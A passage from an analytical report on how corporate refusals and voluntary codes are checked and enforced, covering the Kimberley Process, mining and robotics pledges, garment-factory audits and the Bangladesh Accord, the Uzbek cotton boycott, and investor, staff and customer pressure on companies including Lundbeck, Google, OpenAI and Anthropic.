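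| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, 2000 | Oil and mining companies, governments and campaign groups | Mainly the use of guards credibly implicated in abuses | Companies report on themselves to other members | Questions from members, and possibly expulsion |
| World Heritage pledge, 2003 | Members of the International Council on Mining and Metals | Exploring or mining in World Heritage sites | Companies assess themselves, with outside assurance | Possible loss of membership |
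| Robot makers' pledge, 2022 | Six robotics companies | Arming general-purpose robots, or helping others to do so | Each company | Nothing specified |

The Kimberley Process has the strongest sanction of the four codes because governments write its rules into national law, so customs can seize diamonds from traders who break them. More than 90 percent of the world's diamonds pass through India for cutting and polishing, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026), so controls at a few borders can cover most of the trade. However, smugglers can still mix forbidden stones with legal ones before export.

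The Kimberley Process's weakness is that it defines a conflict diamond as one that rebels or their allies use to finance a war against a legitimate government. This leaves out diamonds that finance a government's own violence. In 2013 South Africa's mining minister claimed that 99 percent of traded diamonds were conflict-free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). Even if that figure was accurate, it included diamonds mined under the armed control of a national army.

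The gap became clear in Zimbabwe, where soldiers killed some 200 people when they took control of the Marange diamond fields in 2008. In November 2011 the Kimberley Process allowed exports from Marange. Global Witness, the campaign group whose investigations had helped create the scheme, left the following month, objecting also to the scheme's failures in Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. A second founding group, now called IMPACT, left in 2017.

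Their departures embarrassed the scheme but did not change its definition. It had 54 participants in 2013 and now has 60, representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Governments don't lose diamond revenue when a campaign group leaves. The groups that stayed can attend meetings and publish criticism, but they have no vote.

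Reformers tried again at the plenary meetings in Dubai in November 2025 and New Delhi in December 2026. Before the New Delhi meeting, the president of the industry's World Diamond Council asked for "a decision on two words". The meeting ended without one, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. Participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war in Ukraine. They did agree on the secretariat's budget and chose Armenia as a future chair.

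The scheme decides by consensus, which creates a version of the one-seller problem, since any one participant can block a reform. If each of 60 participants independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting a reform, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 30 percent. The chance is lower still when the reform targets some of the participants. The consensus rule probably helped persuade so many governments to join, but it now lets any of them block changes to the definition they joined under.

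The scheme can act when a case fits that definition. It suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels seized power there, and did not lift the last restrictions until 2024. Smugglers kept moving stones out of the country, but no longer with valid certificates.

### Guards and World Heritage sites

The Voluntary Principles require much less of their members. Oil and mining companies often work where the army or police guard their sites, sometimes because the law requires it. In 2000, the British and American governments brought companies and campaign groups together to agree on how to manage the risk of abuses by guards. Companies promise to assess that risk, screen private guards and report credible allegations to the authorities. A company that gives equipment to soldiers is also supposed to monitor how they use it, which is close to an end-use check.

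By the early 2020s the initiative had about ten governments and thirty companies as members. Members discuss one another's reports, but much of this is confidential. Confidentiality may encourage a company to admit a problem, but it also means outsiders rarely learn of it. Amnesty International left in 2013 over the lack of accountability.

The principles create no legal duties and cannot force a company to compensate victims, who have to seek a remedy elsewhere. In 2001 villagers from the Indonesian province of Aceh sued ExxonMobil in an American court over killings and torture that they blamed on soldiers guarding its gas operations. ExxonMobil denied responsibility and settled only in 2023, shortly before the trial.

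The World Heritage pledge is easier to check than either of the other two, because the sites have official boundaries and a mine is hard to hide from satellites. In August 2003 the 15 companies then in the International Council on Mining and Metals promised not to explore or mine in World Heritage sites. The council has since made the promise a condition of membership, and repeated it in 2024 in a wider statement on nature. The pledge has lasted more than twenty years, probably in part because members give up little by keeping it. Few World Heritage sites have deposits valuable enough to justify a public fight.

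A precise promise doesn't cover similar harms just outside its terms. In 2020 Rio Tinto, one of the companies that had made the pledge, blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia that people had used for 46,000 years. This did not break the pledge, because the shelters were not on the World Heritage List.

The boundaries can also move. In 2012 the World Heritage Committee accepted Tanzania's request to redraw the edge of the Selous Game Reserve so that a uranium deposit lay outside it. A subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear group, controls the project and opened a pilot processing plant there in 2025. Rosatom is not a member of the council. It takes only one willing company to mine a deposit, but members' refusals probably still protect some sites, because large mines need money and skills that few other companies have.

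### Robots with guns

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter promising not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible". The letter did not object to the weapons that armies already had, and it left the companies free to sell unarmed robots to armies.

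Ghost Robotics, the most obvious willing seller of armed robots, did not sign the pledge. It supplies four-legged robots to the American military, and the year before it had let a weapons company show one carrying a rifle at a trade fair. More recently Foundation, an American start-up, has openly developed humanoid robots for military use. The pledge therefore did not keep armed robots from armies that wanted them, though it may have kept some of the best machines off that market.

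It did not do even that reliably. In 2023 American marines tested a rocket launcher on a small robot that reporters identified as a Unitree model. The next year Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that also looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military. That may be true, since anyone can buy its cheaper robots through a reseller and attach a weapon. A promise to review customers' plans is of little use for products sold this way.

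Two signatories have since been sold, at least in part. Intrinsic, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought Open Robotics' commercial arm within weeks of the letter, and Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023. The letter contained nothing about new owners. Alphabet's position is particularly unclear because Google dropped its own promise on weapons in 2025.

Boston Dynamics went further than the letter required and supported a Massachusetts bill to ban arming robots, with exceptions that include military contractors. This makes sense for a company worried about less scrupulous competitors, because a law would bind the companies that did not sign and would avoid the antitrust problem. This bill, however, would leave the military market open.

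### A wide code or a strict one

The organisers of a code usually have to choose between having many members and setting demanding terms. Nash describes trade associations as having to be careful about how much they demand, because they depend on members' fees and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. Some chemical companies reportedly resigned when their association pressed them to do more under Responsible Care.

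When each refusal reduces the harm, a small strict code can easily be better than a wide weak one. Suppose 25 companies that pollute equally would join a wide code and cut their emissions by 10 percent, while only five would join a strict code and cut theirs by 80 percent. The wide code would remove as much pollution as closing two and a half companies, and the strict code as much as closing four. The strict code also wouldn't give the other 20 companies credit they haven't earned.

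If a customer needs only one seller, a refusal by five companies achieves little when 20 others can supply the product. A wide code with weak terms doesn't solve this, because it works only if every member keeps refusing, and it gives them little reason to. Codes have the best chance in markets with few possible suppliers. If only five companies can make the product and each has a 99 percent chance of continuing to refuse, the chance that all five will is about 95 percent. Organisers should therefore find the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies, which may be makers of ingredients or specialised chips, and ask those companies to accept strict terms.

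A few strong members can also extend a code by requiring the companies they trade with to follow it, as the chemical manufacturers did with their distributors. This approach works for a refusal if the members supply something that their competitors' distributors also need, as Morris & Dickson needed Fresenius Kabi's propofol.

A company that is afraid of refusing alone can also announce that its refusal will begin once suppliers with, say, 90 percent of the market have adopted the same policy. Treaties often use such a threshold. The threshold removes the fear of losing business for nothing, but every company may wait for the others. A lawyer also needs to approve the announcement because it can look like an invitation to collude.

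The mining industry is trying to create a standard that is strict but that many companies will join. In October 2024 the International Council on Mining and Metals and three other industry bodies published a single draft standard to replace their separate ones, with foundational, good and leading levels of practice. A company with a poor record could join at the foundational level and work its way up. That would bring more mines under inspection, but adverse selection would return if companies could advertise their membership without disclosing their level.

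## Checking compliance: apparel codes before and after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands have sent auditors into their suppliers' factories since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to learn what those auditors miss. But a brand that promises not to buy goods made in harmful conditions is controlling its own purchases, while the drug makers Lundbeck and Pfizer tried to control what other people did with a product after it left the warehouse.

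A factory owner lets an inspector in because the brand may otherwise order elsewhere, but a prison that has obtained a drug has no reason to show its storeroom to the manufacturer. An inspector can also return to a factory to check whether the owner has fitted a fire door, while a diverted vial could be anywhere. And brands usually want a bad factory to improve and keep its orders, whereas a company that refuses to supply wants the use to stop.

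The lessons about checkers do carry over. Whether they are looking for locked exits or missing vials, someone has to choose them, pay them and decide who reads their reports. The clothing industry has also tried giving outsiders a right to enforce its promises, and a drug maker or an AI company could do the same.

### How a social audit works

A social audit is an inspection of working conditions, typically by one or two auditors who spend a day or a few days at a factory. They walk through the building, compare the payroll with time records, read permits and interview some of the workers. They discuss the problems with managers and write a report with a list of corrections. Sometimes the brand pays, but often the factory does, especially if it sells to several brands and can show them all the same certificate. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) note in *When industrial democracy meets corporate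 social responsibility* that the reports usually belong to the client and that workers' representatives have no part in the inspection.

Factory managers often know the date of an audit in advance. They can keep a second set of time records, coach workers on their answers, or send urgent orders to a subcontractor the auditor never visits. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next job to a more lenient competitor.

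On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, according to the International Accord, a safety agreement that now covers Pakistan. About three weeks earlier the Italian firm RINA, relying on a local partner's inspection, had certified the factory under SA8000, a well-regarded labour standard that includes fire safety. Many victims died behind locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire over an extortion demand, but this doesn't explain why the exits were locked. Either the auditors did not try the doors or managers had unlocked them for the visit, and a brand couldn't have known which from the certificate.

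Large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, on 23 April 2013. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but several thousand garment workers went back in under pressure from their managers. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Donaghey and Reinecke report that auditors had recently inspected two of the factories inside, Phantom Apparels and New Wave Style, against the standard of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme that European retailers use. Its organisers said afterwards that its audits did not cover the structure of buildings, so an auditor could have followed every instruction and still missed the danger. The workers had seen the cracks, but they had no union strong enough to back them if they refused to go in.

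Audits still miss problems that workers could easily report. *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says* (Swagath, 2026) describes findings that wage audits in Pakistan's garment industry do not protect workers from underpayment.

### What large studies of audits found

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less training, and when all its members were men. But the study counts only the violations that auditors recorded, and nobody knows how many there were. Factories that pay for their own audits may be somewhat better run, but it is hard to see why factories audited by all-male teams would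 be too.

Sarosh Kuruvilla, who studies labour relations at Cornell University, examined more than 40,000 audits from a single auditing company for a 2021 book. The company's auditors judged that about 45 percent of the audits rested on false or unreliable records. The company's clients may not be typical. The figure also leaves out any forgery that fooled the auditors, so the true share for these factories could be higher.

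Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens when auditors' incentives change, which neither study above shows. They worked in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. At about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

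This is the best evidence that auditors' independence matters. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, and a second inspector can repeat a pollution reading much more easily than an interview with a frightened worker.

### The Accord and the Alliance

Campaign groups and Bangladeshi unions had drafted a safety agreement before Rana Plaza, but it needed four companies to sign before it could take effect, and fewer than four did. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour-rights groups, Gap took part in the talks but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme. After the collapse, the draft became the basis of the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually signed the Accord with the global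 union federations IndustriALL and UNI and eight Bangladeshi unions.

Gap and Walmart led a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which began in July 2013. It had 29 member companies, all but one of them North American. The table compares the two founding agreements.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Unions can take a brand to binding arbitration | Members owe fees, but outsiders cannot enforce anything |
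| Union role | As many steering committee seats as the brands, under a neutral chair | No seat on the board; an advisory committee |
| Inspection | An independent chief inspector chooses and directs the inspectors | Each brand chooses inspectors from an approved list |
| Publication | Full report on each factory within six weeks | Reports go to members; the public gets monthly lists of problems and progress |
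| Funding of repairs | Brands must make sure that factories can afford them | Brands may offer loans |
| Dropping a factory | A brand must stop buying if warnings fail | Each brand decides how to deal with a risky factory |

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement* expressly denied rights to third parties, as Lundbeck's contract with Akorn did. Members also gave up the right to sue one another. When reporters asked Walmart how a worker could enforce the agreement, it said the worker could report a breach to the companies, according to a Clean Clothes Campaign comparison of the two programmes.

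Although companies joined both programmes voluntarily, Alliance members also took on binding duties to fund the work, as Fasterling points out in *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite*. A brand that imported between $100 million and $250 million of Bangladeshi clothing a year owed the Alliance $675,000 annually for five years. If it left after one payment, it had to pay the remaining $2.7 million at once, unless it stopped buying from Bangladesh altogether. In the cost test, this raised k for quitting, but not for staying and neglecting the factories.

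The programmes also differed in how they protected workers who refused to enter a building. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a worker needed only a reasonable justification for believing that the building was unsafe. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's agreement had no such right until April 2014, when its *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) protected a worker who reasonably saw "an imminent and serious danger to his/her life". A worker who sees a crack in a pillar can judge whether the building looks unsafe, but would need an engineer to know whether it is about to fall.

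The Accord's written terms were stronger on every count in the table, but the early results are less clear. By September 2016 the Accord had cut off 41 factories, while the Alliance had suspended 97 and begun action against another 138, even though it covered fewer factories. The Alliance may have been stricter in practice, or it may have offered less help with repairs, so that more factories failed. Both programmes later reported that their factories had fixed about nine in ten of the problems inspectors had found.

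Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed 69 people involved in the two programmes, argue that each pushed the other to improve. The Accord set a high standard, and the Alliance's brands had to adopt parts of it to defend their own programme's credibility. The two programmes also agreed on common building standards and accepted each other's inspections at shared factories. If this is right, the Alliance's record partly reflects pressure from the Accord, so it can't show what a non-binding programme would have achieved alone.

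### Enforcing the Accord, step by step

Workers had rarely been able to enforce a brand's code in court. Donaghey and Reinecke describe an American lawsuit in which Walmart argued that its code existed to protect its own reputation, which left the workers with no right to sue over it. The Accord's 2013 text offered another route:

1. The chief inspector sends a written report to the factory, the brands and any union there within two weeks, and publishes it with the repair plan within six.

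2. Every brand that buys from the factory must require it to make the repairs by a set deadline. The brand must also make them affordable, for instance through higher prices, a loan or a direct payment.

3. If the factory stalls, the brand has to warn it and eventually stop buying.

4. If the brand fails to do this, a union can complain to the steering committee. Three union members, three brand members and a chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, have 21 days to decide by majority vote.

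5. Either side can appeal to an arbitrator, whose award is final. A court in the brand's home country can enforce it under an international treaty.

IndustriALL and UNI took two brands to arbitration, the last step, in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the unions argued the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not ensured that the suppliers could pay for them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the unions filed the first case on 8 July and the second on 11 October, and that the three arbitrators took office in February 2017. In September the arbitrators ruled that the unions had completed the earlier steps and that the claims could proceed, but they ordered everyone to keep the brands' names confidential.

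One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing. According to IndustriALL, the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. Both companies had met their obligations by June 2018, and the arbitrators closed the cases on 17 July.

The $2 million is at most about $13,300 per factory, which pays for fire doors and alarms but not for much structural work. Still, an ordinary voluntary code would have produced no payment. The cases raised k for every signatory, because brands now knew that the unions would use the arbitration clause. The cases did little to raise b, because the public never learned the two brands' names. Because the brands settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand must contribute to repairs.

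The unions got their lawyers for free, according to IndustriALL. If a refusal to supply relies on arbitration, it should include funding for whoever has to bring the case, or the right to arbitration may go unused.

Later versions of the Accord made arbitration easier to start. In the first cases, the parties had to agree on procedural rules and a legal seat after the dispute had begun. The current text, the International Accord (2023), sets both in advance and provides for one arbitrator instead of three. A member of the Accord's staff investigates first, and the parties can also try mediation.

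### Expiry and renewal

The 2013 Accord lasted until 2018. The brands signed a second agreement, which was due to end on 31 May 2021. By then a new Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, had taken over the inspections. Unions and campaign groups feared that the council would not hold individual brands to legally binding duties, and the parties extended the agreement by three months while they negotiated, as FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported.

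Under the deal they reached, the council kept the inspections, while the brands' legal duties stayed in a separate agreement with the unions. Eastern Eye's *Retailers unions extend worker safety accord in Bangladesh* noted that the council never took over the power to pursue brands in their home countries' courts. The separate agreement ran until October 2023, when the parties replaced it with the current one.

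Factory owners, whom the 2013 Accord had left out, hold a third of the seats on the council's board. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), their share of the running costs of the council, which inspects their factories, was to rise from 30 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025 and 2026. This arrangement is less worrying than a factory hiring its own auditor, because no single owner can choose the inspector, but owners as a group now have influence over the budget. The brands and unions can withdraw their support from the council if they lose confidence in it.

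In September 2026 the International Accord announced that it had 300 signatories, the most ever. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, which employ more than 3.4 million people. The Accord says workers in Bangladesh have been able to use its complaints system for problems other than safety since November 2025.

The main agreement expires on 31 December 2026 but renews automatically until the end of 2029 unless one side gives at least 90 days' notice, by 2 October 2026. IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023) described the renewal as needing no negotiations. But IndustriALL reported that in April 2026 its general secretary, Atle Høie, asked whether brands would "treat the renegotiation as an opportunity to water it down".

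The Bangladesh agreement has the same expiry date but no renewal clause of its own. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* describes the automatic renewal as if it covered Bangladesh too, and the parties may well have meant it to. But a brand that wanted to leave could argue that its duties there end in December even if the main agreement continues. When a promise is split between a main contract and an annex, putting the renewal clause in both would help prevent this kind of dispute.

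Pakistan's agreement began in 2023 with 143 brands and expired at the end of 2025, so brands had to sign again to stay in. By February 2026 just over 100 of them had signed the new version, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *At a decisive moment, some brands seem to deprioritise worker safety*. Some of the others were still getting internal approval, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, had indicated that they did not intend to sign, which IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* called "completely unacceptable". Arbitration can hold a brand to an agreement while it lasts, but can't make the brand sign the next one. The new version renews automatically, so a brand that wants to leave Pakistan's programme will have to opt out.

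### Effects on workers

Completed repairs are a good sign, but they don't show whether workers are better off. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, the economist Laura Boudreau (2024) reports a randomised trial she ran with the Alliance in 84 Bangladeshi factories. The law already required each factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many committees were inactive or existed only on paper. The Alliance enforced the requirement in about half of the factories, chosen at random. These factories complied better with the law and improved slightly on measures of safety, with no sign that wages, employment or productivity suffered. The gains came mostly from factories that were already well managed.

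Because enforcement was assigned at random, better management or richer customers can't explain the difference between the groups. But fatal accidents are too rare for a trial of 84 factories to show whether the committees save lives. The trial followed the factories for only months, so it doesn't show whether the committees keep working once brands stop watching. All the factories supplied Alliance members, so the results can't be used to compare the Accord with the Alliance. The trial does show that brands can get factories to obey a law without giving unions any right to sue, at least while the brands want the law obeyed.

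Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to compare changes in pay and conditions across the country's garment industry with changes in other industries. Garment workers' conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations relative to those of other workers. If conditions follow a bell curve, that would move a worker from the middle of the old range to around the top fifth.

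However, the study measures the combined effect of everything that changed for garment workers after Rana Plaza. Brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors, reporters watched the industry closely, and in December 2013 the government raised the minimum wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. The wage rise makes it especially hard to isolate the inspections' effect on pay. The study also surveyed people in work, so it doesn't show what happened to those who lost their jobs when a factory closed.

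### The pledge against Uzbek cotton

For decades the government of Uzbekistan forced huge numbers of people, including schoolchildren, teachers and doctors, to pick cotton each autumn. More than 300 brands and retailers signed a pledge not to knowingly use Uzbek cotton until the government ended the practice and the ILO independently verified that it had. The pledge was a refusal to buy, and unlike the AI companies' promises, it specified the conditions under which it would end.

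In March 2022 the Cotton Campaign, the coalition behind the boycott, ended it after independent Uzbek monitors found no systematic, government-imposed forced labour in the 2021 harvest. The brands could then drop their refusal without anyone accusing them of breaking a promise. Because the boycott was conditional rather than permanent, the government also knew what it had to do to get its customers back.

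It is harder to say how much the pledge contributed. Uzbekistan got a new president in 2016 who wanted foreign investment, and the World Bank and the American government had also been pressing for change. Brands struggled to keep the pledge, because spinning mills blend cotton from several countries and few brands knew which mills their suppliers used. The pledge ruled out only "knowingly" using Uzbek cotton, so a brand that had never asked where its cotton came from could use it without breaking the pledge.

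Forced labour suited this kind of condition because monitors could interview pickers across the country during each annual harvest. The monitors needed the government to tolerate their work, and police had detained some of them in earlier years. A company that refuses to sell surveillance software to a police force could set a similar condition, such as a new law and two years of clean reports from an independent inspector, but only if the police let the inspector in.

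### What a checker of a refusal needs

**Access** is usually the hardest part of checking compliance for a company that refuses to supply, because the refused customer won't cooperate. The company can write inspection rights into its contracts with distributors, who want to keep its business. Distributors' order books and stock counts would have revealed Morris & Dickson's carton of propofol without anyone entering a prison. A cloud provider that has promised not to read customers' files needs a narrower arrangement, such as letting an outside reviewer see contracts, billing records and engineers' notes. The checker should also hear directly from staff, who may know about problems first, as the workers at Rana Plaza knew about the cracks.

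An auditor's **independence** depends on who can hire and dismiss them. If several companies make the same refusal, they can pay auditors from a common fund and have them assigned at random, as in Gujarat. A company acting alone can appoint its auditor for a fixed term and let an outside body veto a dismissal. Either way, a second auditor should repeat a sample of the work.

**Publication** needs a deadline that the company can't move. The Accord publishes reports on named factories but keeps secret which brand buys from which factory, which protects some commercial information without hiding the results. A checker of refusals to supply could publish the number of orders reviewed, the number refused and every confirmed diversion, but not the names of lawful customers. The report should also state what the checker did not examine, so that readers don't mistake an audit of working hours for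 an inspection of the building.

**A penalty** has to be one somebody is willing to use. Cutting off a factory can put thousands of people out of work, and cutting off a drug distributor can leave hospitals short of drugs, so the company needs smaller steps to take first, such as a fine or closer inspection. The company also has to face a penalty if it ignores the checker's findings. Under the Accord, unions can start a case without the brand's permission, and a company refusing to supply harmful uses could give the same right to a patients' group, a union or a campaign group like Reprieve.

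## Who punishes a company that gives way: customers, investors and staff

Nobody has a right to enforce most corporate refusals. If the company gives way, only people who can withdraw something it needs can punish it. Investors can sell their shares, employees can leave, and customers can buy elsewhere. In the cost test, b covers the reactions of customers and investors, and s covers those of staff. Disapproval from anyone else does the company little harm unless it spreads to one of these groups.

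### Danish pension funds and Lundbeck

Shareholders usually learn about a misused product from the press, but large shareholders can then get a meeting with management. In May 2011, while Lundbeck was still saying it could do nothing about executions, the Danish pension fund Unipension sold its entire stake, partly because it thought Lundbeck had told the public and investors too little, according to the pensions magazine IPE. World Coalition's *Pressure mounts on Lundbeck to halt supply of execution drugs* (2011) put the sale at more than $8 million. ATP, Denmark's largest pension fund, kept its shares and asked for an explanation. By late June, Lundbeck was telling its distributors about the new controls, The Hindu reported.

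Maya Foa of Reprieve told IPE that investors had been "a crucial factor". Lundbeck said that foreign investors had shown almost no interest and had not influenced the decision, but that it had considered the views of ATP and other Danish funds. Both accounts could be true, though Reprieve had a reason to stress the investors' part because it wanted other drug makers to fear their shareholders. Doctors and journalists were pressing Lundbeck at the same time, and nobody can say how much each group contributed.

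The $8 million can't have mattered much in itself. Lundbeck was worth several billion dollars, and when a fund sells shares another investor buys them, so the company loses no cash. The campaign against companies operating in South Africa under apartheid was much larger, but Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* that divestment announcements had no discernible effect on those companies' share prices. Unipension's sale probably mattered as public criticism from a respected institution in Lundbeck's home country, and as a warning that ATP might follow.

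Lundbeck also lost very little by giving in to the funds. It told the Associated Press (2011) that pentobarbital "was never an important part of its business", and it gave up only the prison orders. Because m + r was close to zero, even a small b would have been enough. The case therefore doesn't show that investors could make a company abandon a market it depends on.

Reprieve used the same approach with other manufacturers. Its *What role can investors play?* credits the Danish Doctors Pension Fund with helping to change Hospira's position in 2013. The following year the German fund manager DJE Kapital sold its shares in Mylan (Ward, 2014, *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions*). The shares were worth roughly $70 million. A headline that Reprieve reproduced called the sale a "$70 million hit", but Mylan did not lose that sum.

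Pension funds can stay interested longer than newspapers, because many review their holdings every year against a written policy. But their influence ends when the company sells the product. After Lundbeck sold Nembutal to Akorn, the Danish funds that had pressed for controls on its distribution held shares in a company that no longer made the drug.

### Google's staff in 2018

Employees often know about a contract before anyone outside does, and replacing them is slow and expensive. In April 2018 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to oppose Project Maven, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Managers defended the contract at first, but on 1 June they told staff that Google would not renew it.

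The incentives favoured the protesters at Google. The military contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, although managers hoped for much more military work later. Google was also competing with other companies for a small number of AI researchers, so losing staff over the contract would have done it serious harm.

No comparable revolt followed when Google deleted its promise on weapons in February 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, collected explanations from current and former staff. Layoffs and cost-cutting had made people more afraid for their jobs, and some employees thought managers expected AI to replace engineers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50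 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

All of these changes lower s. An employee who expects to find another job within a week can threaten to leave, but one who expects to search for six months probably won't. If every large AI company sells to the military, a researcher who objects also has fewer employers to move to.

### The staff letters of 2026

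When the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The number of signatures rose quickly. Axios counted more than 200 on 27 February in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that by 10 March there were nearly 900, and that employees of rival companies had also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

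OpenAI and Google both signed with the Pentagon anyway. OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, and agreed to renegotiate parts of the contract after a public outcry. Google conceded less to its staff. Close to 600 employees signed a letter when news of its likely deal leaked in April, and one researcher told Nolan that about 1,000 had signed by early May. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to.

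A thousand signatures now represent about half of one percent of the roughly 190,000 employees at Google's parent company. In early 2018, when it had about 85,000 employees, nearly 5 percent signed a protest letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because a hundred AI specialists can do more damage by leaving than a thousand employees in other departments. But few of the signatories have left, and a company can ignore a letter if it expects the people who signed it to stay.

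Many Google employees also didn't know what there was to protest. The same researcher said that Google never clearly told them it was negotiating with the Pentagon or had signed a contract. And because the models run on classified networks, the people who built them can't see what the military does with them. In 2018, by contrast, staff could read about Maven on internal mailing lists. A company that wants its employees to help uphold a refusal could promise to tell them about any relevant contract before it signs.

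### What ChatGPT and Claude users did

Customers usually know less about a contract than staff do, but they can leave faster, since switching AI apps takes a few minutes. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal the next day, so users could easily compare the two.

The best measurements come from the market research company Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates for American phones. The table shows the change from the previous day.

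| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Friday +14%, Saturday −13%, Sunday −5% | Friday +37%, Saturday +51% |
| Daily users | Saturday −13%, Sunday −5% | Friday +12%, Saturday +5%, Sunday +8% |
| Uninstalls | Saturday +295% | Not given |
| In-app revenue | Not given | Friday +28%, Saturday +25% |

Claude's downloads doubled and its revenue rose 60 percent in two days. It was the 124th most popular iPhone app in the United States on 28 January and the most popular a month later. On 2 March, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

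ChatGPT's losses are harder to judge. The 295 percent increase means that about four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but Lee doesn't say how many. Some of Saturday's fall in use may be due to the start of the weekend. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down only 2 percent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could double its users by taking less than 2 percent of ChatGPT's.

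The rise in Claude's use had other causes. Claude had climbed more than 100 places in the rankings in the month before, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon, and Anthropic had just made it easier for users to bring over their history from another app. Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, so they show a strong first reaction but not whether the new users stayed.

Campaigners published much larger numbers. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than a million people had taken part, but they counted people who had only signed up on a website or shared a message. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent on the Saturday, but they are no better as a measure because anyone could leave one and keep using ChatGPT.

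OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to add a ban on domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The company kept the contract. Users and staff were complaining at the same time, so it's impossible to tell which group prompted the promise.

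When Google accepted similar terms two months later, it drew much less criticism, even though legal experts told Nolan that its contract appeared weaker than OpenAI's. The Google researcher suspected the company of hoping that "people have moved on and this is the new normal". A company thinking of giving way therefore has a reason to let a competitor go first, because the first to give way suffers a large b and makes the same choice less damaging for those that follow.

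### When the buyers oppose the refusal

In 2000 customers turned against Smith & Wesson, then the largest handgun maker in the United States, because they disliked its restraint. The company faced more than 30 lawsuits, mostly from cities that blamed gun companies for the costs of violence. On 17 March it signed an agreement with the federal government and several cities and states, which promised to drop their suits.

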